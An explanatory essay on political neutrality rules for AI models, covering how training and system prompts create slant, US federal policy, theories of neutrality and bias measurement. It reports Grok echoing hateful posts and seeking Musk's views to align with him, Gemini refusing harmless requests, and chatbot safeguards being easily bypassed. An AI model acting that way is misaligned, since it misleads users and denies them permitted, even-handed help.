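# Political neutrality requirements for AI models and the risk of partisan use

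## How an AI model comes to have a political slant, and who sets rules about it

A political neutrality requirement for AI is a rule that a model's outputs must not favour a political side. A legislature can set such a rule by law, a government can write it into its contracts for buying AI, and a company can adopt it as its own policy. The United States chose to use contracts in July 2025, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), which limits federal agencies to models built to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Supporters of such requirements point to models whose answers lean to one side. Critics fear that whoever holds power will decide what counts as leaning. Judging either position requires knowing how a model develops a political slant, meaning a systematic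 tendency to favour one side in its answers, and who can change it.

The models discussed here are mostly large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. An LLM has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next, and it writes an answer by repeating that prediction. Its answer about taxes or abortion depends on the text it learned from, later training that shaped how it answers, and the instructions that come with the question, not on a stored list of political opinions that someone could edit.

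### Training text

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers collect web pages, books and other documents and adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts that text well. Most of this text has nothing to do with politics. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled documents from the data behind three openly documented model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used two other LLMs to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, regardless of its accuracy. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents were labelled left- or right-leaning, and the left-leaning ones outnumbered the right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one, depending on the collection. The true imbalance may be somewhat larger, since the labelling models missed left-leaning documents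 more often than right-leaning ones.

The researchers then gave the models 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, on matters such as free childcare, and compared the models' positions on eight policy issues with the positions in their training documents. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. With only eight issues, the figure for any one model is imprecise. The plausible range for Falcon runs from 0.46 to 0.98, and the result for Pythia was not statistically significant. The researchers also did not alter the data to see whether a model's positions would change with it. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if models pick up much of their politics in pre-training, before anyone deliberately tries to shape their political views.

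The developer controls this stage but can change it only slowly, because a different mix of text requires new data collection and a new training run, which for a leading model takes months and a great deal of money. The new mix might not change the model's politics, either. Ceron and colleagues studied model families whose data did not overlap and found that the political positions in the collections still leaned the same way, differing mainly in strength.

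### Post-training

A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, the developer trains it on example conversations. People or other models then compare pairs of answers, and further training pushes the model towards the preferred ones. A rater who finds one answer on immigration fairer than another therefore slightly influences the model's politics, whether or not they are aware of it.

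OLMo 3's post-training datasets are tiny next to its main pre-training collection, with 3 gigabytes of example conversations and 810 megabytes of preference data against 4.05 terabytes. Political documents are rarer in the smaller sets, at about 2.5%, but more lopsided. Ceron and colleagues counted roughly six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in the example conversations, and more than four to one in the preference data. The model's positions leaned the same way before and after post-training. These findings cover only one model family, however, and its makers had published everything.

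Developers can also use this stage to shape the model deliberately, by writing guidelines for its behavior and then training and grading it against them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document of this kind, uses a political debate to show why a model needs default instructions, because without them it is unclear how the model should reconcile a neutral stance with the user's request. Some of these defaults give way when the context suggests that the user wants something else. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance.

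A new round of post-training takes days or weeks. The developer can do it, but so can anyone with a copy of the model's weights, and some business customers can do it through the developer's own service. Such efforts have so far changed models' politics only modestly. Ceron and colleagues, reviewing earlier attempts at steering, report that researchers could make models slightly less left-leaning.

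### Instructions, filters and terms of use

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It is written in ordinary prose, and a change to it requires no retraining and can take effect within minutes. A model's developer writes the system prompt for its own chatbot, and a business that builds a product on somebody else's model writes another. OpenAI ranks instructions in case they conflict. According to McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the company's platform rules override everything else, developers who build on the model may customise it within those rules, and users may shape answers within the limits set by both.

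Content filters are separate software that checks users' requests or the model's draft answers and blocks some of them. A filter that blocked jokes about one party's politicians but not the other's would give the service a political slant even if the model had none. Whoever runs the service controls the filters and can change them within hours or days.

The usage policy sets out what customers may do with the model, and a developer can revise it by publishing a new version. The policy does not change the model's answers, but a ban on writing campaign material, for example, would affect who gets to use the model in politics, and enforcing the ban selectively would affect this more.

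A government that buys an LLM may not be dealing with the company that made any of these choices. In a December memo to federal agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) notes that agencies commonly get LLMs through resellers and software integrators. He suggests that an agency needing more information ask these sellers what they have added, such as classifiers, system prompts, further training or filters. Such additions can give a slant to a model that was even-handed when it left its developer.

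### Gemini's images, February 2024

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini app. Within weeks, users were posting historically inaccurate pictures it had made, which showed people of various ethnicities. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, the pictures often downplayed or ignored white people. Google stopped the app from generating images of people on 22 February.

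Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players, because it has users all over the world. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range made no sense, such as people in a particular historical setting. Over time, the model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests as if they were sensitive.

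The White House later explained the episode differently. In the preamble to the 2025 order, the Executive Office of the President cited a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and attributed this to training that placed "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) above accuracy. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because Google did choose to show a range of people, which is a judgement about values as well as a product decision. By its own account, though, it did not choose the absurd results. A rule against deliberate slant would have to specify whether it is aimed at that choice or at the unintended results. Google could turn the feature off at once, but restoring it would take longer because Raghavan promised extensive testing first.

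### Grok's system prompt, May and July 2025

Elon Musk owns both xAI, which develops Grok, and X, the social network where Grok answers questions in public. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that by 2025 people on X were using Grok to settle arguments. In February 2025, users noticed that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI executive, told users that an employee who had come from OpenAI was responsible, that Musk had not been involved, and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

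For a few hours on 14 May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) describes a user who asked how often HBO had changed its name and got a short answer followed by a rant about "white genocide". xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that this violated company policy. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, tighten that review and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

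Over the holiday weekend of 4 July, xAI deliberately changed Grok's instructions after Musk had complained that the model was "parroting legacy media". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, quotes the new instructions, which told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. By 8 July Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler".

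xAI apologised and blamed a software error. Its statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces at length, traces the trouble to a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July that brought a set of discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours. By testing Grok with and without particular lines, engineers found three that mattered. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply in an engaging, human way, with the result that it echoed whatever hatred was already in a thread. This account leaves the deliberate instruction about politically incorrect claims in the background, although xAI withdrew that one too, on 8 July, and restored it a week later. On either version, a few sentences of plain English were enough.

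Changing the system prompt shifted Grok's ordinary political answers quickly but not precisely. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts that xAI had used at different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt but named the left under the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, above all on government and the economy, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version sold to businesses without xAI's editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

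In another problem that July, the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched the web for Musk's opinion when users asked what it thought about something. Its prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk, so inspecting the prompt would not have revealed this behavior. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no views of its own and looked for its maker's views to align itself with the company. xAI responded by adding another line to the prompt, telling Grok to rely on independent analysis.

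### Who can make rules

Developers make most of the rules that matter day to day, because they control the training and the prompts and can change both without anyone's permission. Other rule-makers have to rely on developers to put their rules into practice.

The White House can direct the federal government's own conduct through executive orders, which a president can sign in a day and a successor can revoke as quickly. Trump's order sets a condition that companies must accept to sell to the government. He wrote in it that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private ...", and a company that sells nothing to the government can ignore the order. A company that does sell to the government may find it cheaper to maintain one model for all its customers, in which case the condition would also affect the public.

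The order is only a few pages long, so it leaves most practical questions open. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, answers them in memos to agencies. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law-journal article about OMB's earlier AI memos, calls such documents "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into structures and procedures. The neutrality memo, issued by OMB director Russell Vought, binds agencies directly and suppliers only through their contracts. It expires after two years unless the director extends it.

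The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's central purchasing, writes the contract language itself. In autumn 2026 it issued an AI clause as a class deviation, an authorised departure from purchasing regulations that an agency can use before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation, a process that includes a public comment period.

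Congress could overrule all three by writing a neutrality standard into law, forbidding agencies to apply one, or refusing to fund enforcement. It has already legislated on how the government uses AI, in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget relied on both acts in a Biden-era memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Trump's order cites the president's general authority but no statute that defines political neutrality.

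States can set terms for their own purchases and pass laws that apply to companies doing business there. They can also write letters, as five states did in August 2024 when they publicly urged Musk to fix Grok after it gave out election misinformation, according to AFP. The White House has been trying to limit states' power to regulate AI. GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* describes an executive order against what the Trump administration calls a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes, and predicts that states will challenge the order.

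Those disputes would go to the courts, which can block an order, a contract term or a state law, but only after somebody with a legal claim sues. The final section of the neutrality order says the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a citizen who thinks a federal chatbot is biased cannot sue under it. A supplier that objects to how an agency treats it has to base its claim on the Constitution or a statute instead.

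### Two worries

A handful of companies now shape what a billion people read, and the Grok episodes show how easily one of them can change it. WUSF (2025) reports that after Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, a favourite theme of his. Ceron and colleagues cite an estimate that around 13% of eligible British voters may have used conversational AI to inform their choice at the polls. The same research found that people learned about as much about politics that way as from searching the web, so the practice is not harmful in itself. But chatbot users see one answer at a time, and few will compare it with an answer from the month before.

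The other worry is that a government must decide what counts as a slant before it can require a supplier to correct one. Trump's order names only one ideology as an example, DEI, which his own party opposes. GSA dropped most of the order's vocabulary from its contract clause after companies objected, but it kept the right to suspend a model at any time and to test models for what the clause, as quoted by Will, calls "unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". The clause doesn't specify those other factors, so a later administration could choose new ones without rewriting it.

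## What political neutrality can mean for an AI model

Officials who apply GSA's clause will have to decide for themselves what counts as ideological content, and the word "neutral" gives them little help. The philosopher Gaus complained in *Liberal Neutrality* that most of his colleagues seem to know whether they support neutrality but are confused about what it is. Anthropic, which develops Claude, concedes in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no agreed way to measure it.

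At least six meanings are in use, and a model can satisfy one while violating another. Four questions bring out the differences:

- Was the 2020 US presidential election stolen?
- Do humans cause climate change?
- Should abortion be legal?
- Should a hiring tool correct for differences between groups, for instance if it scores women lower than men on average?

The election and climate questions have factual answers, though both divide American voters by party. Joe Biden won the election, courts rejected dozens of lawsuits over the result, and recounts in Georgia and Wisconsin confirmed it. Scientists attribute nearly all the warming since the nineteenth century to human activity. The abortion question is mostly about values, such as the moral status of a fetus and a woman's authority over her own body. The hiring question involves both facts and values. A statistician can check whether the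 tool predicts job performance equally well for men and women, but not whether an employer should accept a less accurate tool to make hiring more even. US law bars employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex, but it has also long let applicants challenge tests that screen out one group without a business reason.

### Six meanings

The simplest policy is to decline to take sides. A model can refuse a political question, answer a related question instead, or describe the debate without offering a view. Anthropic has trained Claude to take the last approach on subjects such as abortion and gun control. Developers like outright refusal less. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts refusal without a valid reason as one of five forms of political bias, alongside voicing political opinions as the model's own. Refusals can also favour one side if a model turns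 down the other side's requests more often.

A model can instead give each side equal space. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a "balanced" answer consisted of one short paragraph from each side's perspective and a closing sentence acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. Somebody still has to decide what the sides are. Many Americans would allow abortion in some circumstances but not others, and an answer with one paragraph for "legal" and one for "illegal" may leave out their view.

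A different standard is to treat mirror-image requests alike, which doesn't require any single answer to be balanced. If one user wants a persuasive essay for the Republican healthcare policy and another wants one for the Democratic policy, each should get a one-sided essay of the same quality. Anthropic's example of a failure is a model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and only bullet points for the other.

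A model could also give each view the weight it has among the public. Researchers have often compared models' answers with opinion surveys, but Stray and colleagues point out that nobody argues the distribution of human opinion is neutral. It is also unclear whose opinion a model sold in a hundred countries should match.

Stray and colleagues use the public differently, by asking people on each side what they think of an answer. Each answer gets an approval score between 0 and 1 from each side, s₁ and s₂. The researchers discard any answer if another one does better with one side and no worse with the other. From the rest, they pick the answer with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. Without the first step, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as neutral. When 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 divisive issues, the balanced answers were the neutral choice most often. The two sides'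 approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average, and people liked them only slightly less than answers that took their own side. This is good evidence that a useful kind of neutrality is achievable on questions of value. The study deliberately left out factual disputes. It asked about carbon taxes, for example, but not about whether the climate is changing. On the 2020 election, the same method would favour the wording that least annoyed people who believe the fraud claims, whether or not that wording was accurate.

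Reporting expert consensus handles factual disputes better. The model states a finding where experts agree and sets out the range of views where they don't. Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy similarly gives each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used a definition based on that policy when it had LLMs judge the neutrality of articles in Wikipedia and in xAI's rival encyclopedia. When the researchers repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles without the definition in the prompt, the verdicts hardly changed. This may be because people share a rough idea of neutrality that is good enough for most encyclopedia articles. It may also be because the judging models had learned Wikipedia's idea from their training text.

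Finally, neutrality can mean having no partisan intent. On this view, a developer is neutral if it did not set out to help one side, whatever effect its model has.

The table shows what each meaning would require of a model that faced the four questions.

| Meaning | 2020 election stolen? | Humans cause climate change? | Abortion legal? | Hiring tool corrects for group differences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
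| Decline to take sides | No answer, or a pointer to the official result | No answer, or general facts about climate | No view of its own | A chatbot can decline, but the tool must score applicants somehow |
| Equal space | Fraud claims and rebuttals at equal length | Human and natural causes at equal length | A case for each side | A case for each side |
| Mirror-image requests alike | Equal help for users arguing yes or no | Equal help for users arguing yes or no | Equal help for users arguing yes or no | Equal help for users arguing yes or no |
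| Match public opinion | Mostly no, with a large minority of yes | Mostly yes, with a large minority of no | Mostly "legal in all or most cases" | Depends on how the pollster words the question |
| Report expert consensus | No | Yes | No consensus on the moral question | Agreement on some of the statistics, none on what is fair |
| No partisan intent | Any answer given for non-partisan reasons | Any answer given for non-partisan reasons | Any answer given for non-partisan reasons | Any answer given for non-partisan reasons |

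These meanings of neutrality conflict most over the election. Expert consensus requires rejecting the fraud claims outright, which breaks a rule of equal space. The meanings conflict less on abortion, because describing both cases without choosing would satisfy most of them. Two of the meanings, that a model writes equally good essays for and against a claim and that its developer has no partisan motive, don't determine how the model should answer a user who asks who won the election.

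### Aim, effect and treatment

Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether neutrality concerns intentions or effects. They mostly have in mind a state that must deal fairly with different religions and ways of life. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that their principles of neutrality also apply to private AI developers. The principles fit this case imperfectly, since political parties disagree about facts as well as about how to live.

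John Rawls, the most influential of these philosophers, favoured neutrality of aim, under which the state must do nothing *intended* to promote one general view of the good life over another. He gave up on neutrality of effect as "impracticable" because any set of laws will help some ways of life gain followers and cause others to lose them (quoted in Tahzib, 2019, *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*). Joseph Raz used a stricter notion that combines aim and effect. According to Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, he held that people are neutral in the primary sense only if they help or hinder both parties equally, and do so because the effect is equal.

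For AI models, neutrality of aim is too easy to satisfy. A developer could train a model on the left-leaning mix of text that Ceron and colleagues found without any partisan aim, and the model would count as neutral even if it had a large slant. Tahzib makes the same objection with an example from the philosopher Matthew Kramer, in which a state makes Buddhism its official religion because it expects this to promote civic peace. The state's reason favours no religion, but few people would call the policy neutral.

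Neutrality of effect has the opposite fault, since almost nothing satisfies it. An accurate answer about the 2020 election probably reduces one party's support a little, and an accurate answer about inflation may reduce another's. A developer that had to prevent such effects would have to withhold or distort the answers. It would also need a baseline for measuring those effects. Tahzib describes the difficulty for a country where 60% of people are Christian and 25% atheist. Aiming for equal numbers of Christians and atheists would be absurd, while preserving the present shares would lock in any favouritism that produced them. A model that matched public opinion would likewise lock in any favouritism that had shaped that opinion.

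*Liberal Neutrality* (Patten, 2012) proposes a position between the two, called neutrality of treatment, which assesses the policy itself rather than the reasons behind it or its results. Patten imagines a town that opens a field to any team sport. Softball players use it constantly, while the few cricket fans never manage to assemble two teams. The results are unequal, but the town has treated the two sports alike. Handling mirror-image requests equally applies the same idea to a chatbot. This standard is practical for contracts because a buyer can check it by sending the requests and comparing the answers, without having to know the developer's intentions or predict how users will vote.

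### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others and argue that no AI model can fully achieve it. Some of the premises in their argument are stronger than others.

A developer committed to civility can treat two parties alike, even though that commitment is not itself neutral. Some argue that nobody can deal with a political topic without taking some kind of position, since even a commitment to neutrality affirms values such as tolerance and civility, which some political movements reject. This is right, and the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Neutrality, Political" likewise concludes that a neutrality principle based on certain values cannot be neutral about all values. But someone can still be neutral in a particular dispute for reasons that are not neutral. Patten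 points out that the United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway in order to keep Sweden's friendship.

Their next premise is that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are also a political position. Iwasa, whom they cite, makes a related argument with a numerical example. Suppose one citizen wants −4 units of some good and another wants 6. The state can be neutral between them by supplying 1, which is five units away from each. But if a third citizen wants exactly 1, supplying 1 favours that citizen, and no other amount is equally far from all three. This is a serious argument for a legislature, which has to choose a single abortion law, but a chatbot can describe several possible laws without choosing any of them.

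The lack of a fixed midpoint makes it harder to adjust a model to the political centre. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 11 models and found that their neutral point changed with the language of the prompt. Language accounted for roughly five times as much of the variation as the choice of model did. The shift also differed by topic, so a developer could not correct it with one adjustment per language. Some of the shift may come from the particular translations, which were the same for all the models.

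Fisher and colleagues argue that staying out of a dispute doesn't guarantee neutrality either, because inaction favours the stronger side. Iwasa recounts an example in which two children ask their father to support them in a quarrel, and he knows that the older, stronger child will win if he refuses to intervene. The premise applies most clearly to the hiring tool, where leaving the scores alone determines who gets the job as surely as correcting them does. It applies more weakly to chatbots, though a model that won't discuss the 2020 election still leaves its user with whatever account they heard first.

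Fisher and colleagues add that nobody could verify perfect neutrality, since the consequences of an action are uncertain and intentions are partly hidden. Neutrality could still be possible even if nobody could verify it. They also overstate the difficulty of knowing intentions. Tahzib reports Kramer's reply that finding a law's aim does not require mind-reading, because people can infer it from the law's wording, officials' public statements and the circumstances. The system prompts that xAI published are the same kind of evidence about a developer's aims.

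The last premise is technical. Training text and human raters introduce biases, and because a model's answers vary by chance, a model that is balanced on average can still sometimes give a slanted answer. This part of the argument depends on present methods, which may improve, but OpenAI's experience supports it for now. Even the reference answers the company wrote to illustrate its own standard of objectivity did not get a perfect score on its bias scale.

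Together, these premises make it very unlikely that any model could be perfectly neutral, at least if neutrality means favouring no viewpoint in any respect. A contract that required this would put every supplier in breach, and the buyer could then choose which ones to take action against.

They do not excuse a large slant. Fisher and colleagues argue for approximating neutrality, citing Raz's remark that it "can be a matter of degree". Iwasa instead reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality. That conclusion follows from defining neutrality as equal distance from everyone's wishes. In Iwasa's example, the only way to get close to equal distances is to supply something like 1,000 units, which nobody wants. But few people who want a neutral chatbot have that definition in mind. Tahzib more usefully treats neutrality as having several dimensions, covering justifications,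 intentions and effects, and argues that a state can do better or worse on each without ever being perfect. Models can be compared in the same way. Even without a complete theory of neutrality, we can see that the public Grok of July 2025 was further from it than the version xAI sold to businesses.

### Ways to approximate it

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques, four of which apply to single answers. The model can refuse, or it can avoid the question by saying something related. Asked what share of a budget should go to schools, for example, it might reply that schools serve children aged 5 to 18. Both techniques keep opinions out but are unhelpful, and refusal can do harm if it stops members of a minority from learning their rights. Avoidance can also introduce a slant by accident, since a reply that schools now get 30% may sound like an endorsement of 30%. A third, more informative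 technique is "reasonable pluralism", a term from Rawls, where the model presents all the reasonable viewpoints. This makes answers long, and someone has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable. Fourth, the model can give a slanted answer and label it as slanted. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence even people who know about the bias, so a label is a weak protection.

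Three techniques concern a model's behavior as a whole. "Uniform neutrality" means that the model treats users and topics consistently, so that someone in a conservative state who asks where to register to vote gets as good an answer as someone in a liberal state. "Reflective neutrality" means that the model mirrors each user's own leanings. Such a model is neutral only in a loose sense, since it would tell some users that the election was stolen and others that it was not. Third, the developer can disclose the model's slant, for instance with a "Political Nutrition Label" that breaks the slant down by type and lists its likely sources.

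The remaining technique applies to the whole market. If many models with different slants compete, users can choose among them or compare their answers. The researchers acknowledge that this market does not exist yet, since most models lean left. Such a market would also do little for a civil servant whose agency has bought one chatbot for everybody.

Before anyone can apply a technique for political neutrality, they have to decide which questions it suits. In a small test of models that are now out of date, researchers judged that questions about the rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights needed no balancing and should get a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several perspectives on 68.8% of these questions and avoided another 16.7%. Whether that was excessive caution depends on whether those rights are politically contested, and the researchers acknowledge that their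 choices were subjective.

### When truth and balance conflict

Trump's order requires both truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A model can usually achieve both when discussing abortion, but not when discussing the election or the climate if neutrality means equal space, because half of the answer would be devoted to a false claim. Fisher and colleagues call this problem "both-sidesism", in which a model misleads users by presenting a less credible view as equally valid. They add that information quality may differ between political camps, in which case a model that drew equally on each would have to take in more misinformation.

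The usual solution is to put truth first and require balance only on open questions. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". OpenAI expects more than one side where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". This is sensible, but people can still dispute which viewpoints are legitimate. Rawls's account has a similar gap. Rawls lets public arguments rely on the conclusions of science "when these are not controversial", in a passage that Tahzib quotes. If a political party's rejection is enough to make a finding controversial, a party can reopen any question. If only disagreement among experts counts, people who distrust the experts will see the rule itself as partisan.

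OpenAI notes that framing and selective evidence can slant an answer even when each fact in it is correct. For example, an answer about abortion could list only the risks of the procedure, or only the risks of pregnancy, and still be true throughout.

A model can reduce the conflict by explicitly distinguishing empirical claims from value judgments, as *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, which criticises the company for defaulting to "both sides", proposes. The approach would work well for the hiring tool. The model could report how accurately the tool predicts performance for men and for women, state what the law allows, and leave the employer to decide how much accuracy to give up for more even results. The approach helps less with the 2020 election, where people disagree about the facts.

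Someone therefore has to decide which questions are settled. The developer decides first, when it writes guidelines and instructs its raters. OpenAI has written that it does not want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", which it fears would happen if its models chose which instructions to follow based on the company's view of what is good for society. But deciding which viewpoints are legitimate is also adjudication, though on a narrower scale, and a company that offers a chatbot to the public cannot avoid it. When a government buys the model under a neutrality requirement, its officials can overrule the developer by treating an answer as a breach. Federal agencies have taken different positions on climate change under different presidents, so a model that kept giving the same answer could comply with the requirement under one administration and violate it under the next.

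## How political slant is measured

To decide whether a model meets a neutrality requirement, an official needs a way to measure its slant, and different methods can give very different results. Testers in 2025 and 2026 variously found xAI's models about as even-handed as their best rivals, more left-leaning than those of all but one competitor, or almost uniformly Republican. xAI released new versions between those tests, but the testers also used different methods.

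US policy doesn't specify which method to use. In his memo, Vought tells agencies to get enough information from a supplier to judge compliance, and the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* lists the supplier's own model evaluations among the things agencies may request. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, wrote in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration's push against ideological bias had not yet come with guidance on how to measure it.

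### Questionnaires

The simplest method is to give a model a political quiz written for people. The best-known quiz, the Political Compass, has 62 statements. The respondent chooses "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" or "strongly disagree" for each one, and the quiz converts the answers into a position on an economic scale and a social one. To test a model, a researcher submits each statement with an instruction to choose one of the four answers. This takes little effort, and the result is a point on a chart that is easy to read.

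Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* used political quizzes to test seven chatbots, two of them overtly political. Only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. Most of the chatbots had safeguards against taking political positions, but these were easy to get around, except in Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. This is a problem for the method as well as for the chatbots, because if a tester has to push a model into answering, the answer may depend on how the tester pushed.

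Röttger and co-authors showed in 2024 that models often take different positions on the same statements when researchers reword the instruction or let the models answer freely. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) cite that work in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* and conclude from their own audit that a single left–right scale is not enough to describe a model's political slant.

If the scoring treats a refusal as a middle answer, a model that refuses everything looks like a centrist. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a model avoids questions separately from which way it leans, using item response theory, a statistical method familiar from exam scoring. Measured slant also depends on where the scale puts its centre, so a model could be at the centre of one scale and well off the centre of another. The Political Compass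 has its own centre, whereas *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) compares ChatGPT with the average American and reports a "concerning misalignment of values".

Before the 2026 midterm elections, a research studio called Convovo ran a forced-choice test on Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. It asked them whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. Each model usually chose the same party even in districts that leaned heavily towards the other. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily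 Democratic ones.

OpenAI objected that Convovo had used its developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Evidence from the same campaign supports the company. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people put election questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts, and only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote contained an outright recommendation. A forced choice therefore reveals a leaning that ordinary users seldom see. Forced-choice tests are more relevant to software such as a hiring tool, which has to return a single result.

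### Paired prompts

Paired-prompt tests check whether a model treats mirror-image requests alike. Anthropic published an automated one in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers. The main score is the share of pairs that the grader rated even-handed, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence on both sides. Two other scores measure how often the answers acknowledge the opposing view and how often the model refuses.

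Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and treated these four as roughly level. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The method is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to decide where the political centre is or which side is right. However, the tester must still judge which requests count as mirror images, and most of the topics came from current American politics.

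The comparison was slightly uneven because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their public system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's prompt included instructions to behave in several of the ways the test rewards, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results. This may explain some of Claude's lead over GPT-5, although Gemini, which had no system prompt, scored slightly higher than Claude.

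Because Anthropic was using its own model to grade its own products, it repeated part of the test with other graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades matched GPT-5's on 92% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.1's on 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Models appear to be more consistent than people at this task, but consistent graders can still make the same errors, especially if they were trained on much the same text.

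Newer Claude models score so close to the maximum on even-handedness that the scale has little room left to distinguish a good model from a slightly better one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, rates the model as even-handed as Claude Opus 4.8 and reports that it gave opposing perspectives 70% of the time. The model also refused more often than other recent models, mainly when a user wanted a one-sided persuasive essay or asked it to endorse a position. Most of these refusals were partial, such as a short outline followed by counterarguments, and they usually affected both halves of a pair. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reported a score of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for its predecessor. Refusals fell from 5.1% to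 2.1%.

### Grading answers to realistic questions

OpenAI's October 2025 test scores each answer separately. The company wrote about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative wording. On immigration, for instance, the liberal version complains of "racist border militarization" and the conservative one says the country is "being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, grades the answers for five faults: unjustified refusals, opinions that the tested model presents as its own, language that dismisses the user's view, language that amplifies the user's anger, and coverage of only one side where several are legitimate.

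The final score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI reported that the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The most biased of those earlier models were o3, at 0.138, and GPT-4o, at 0.107. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and did worse on angry ones. Angry liberal questions increased bias more than angry conservative ones did.

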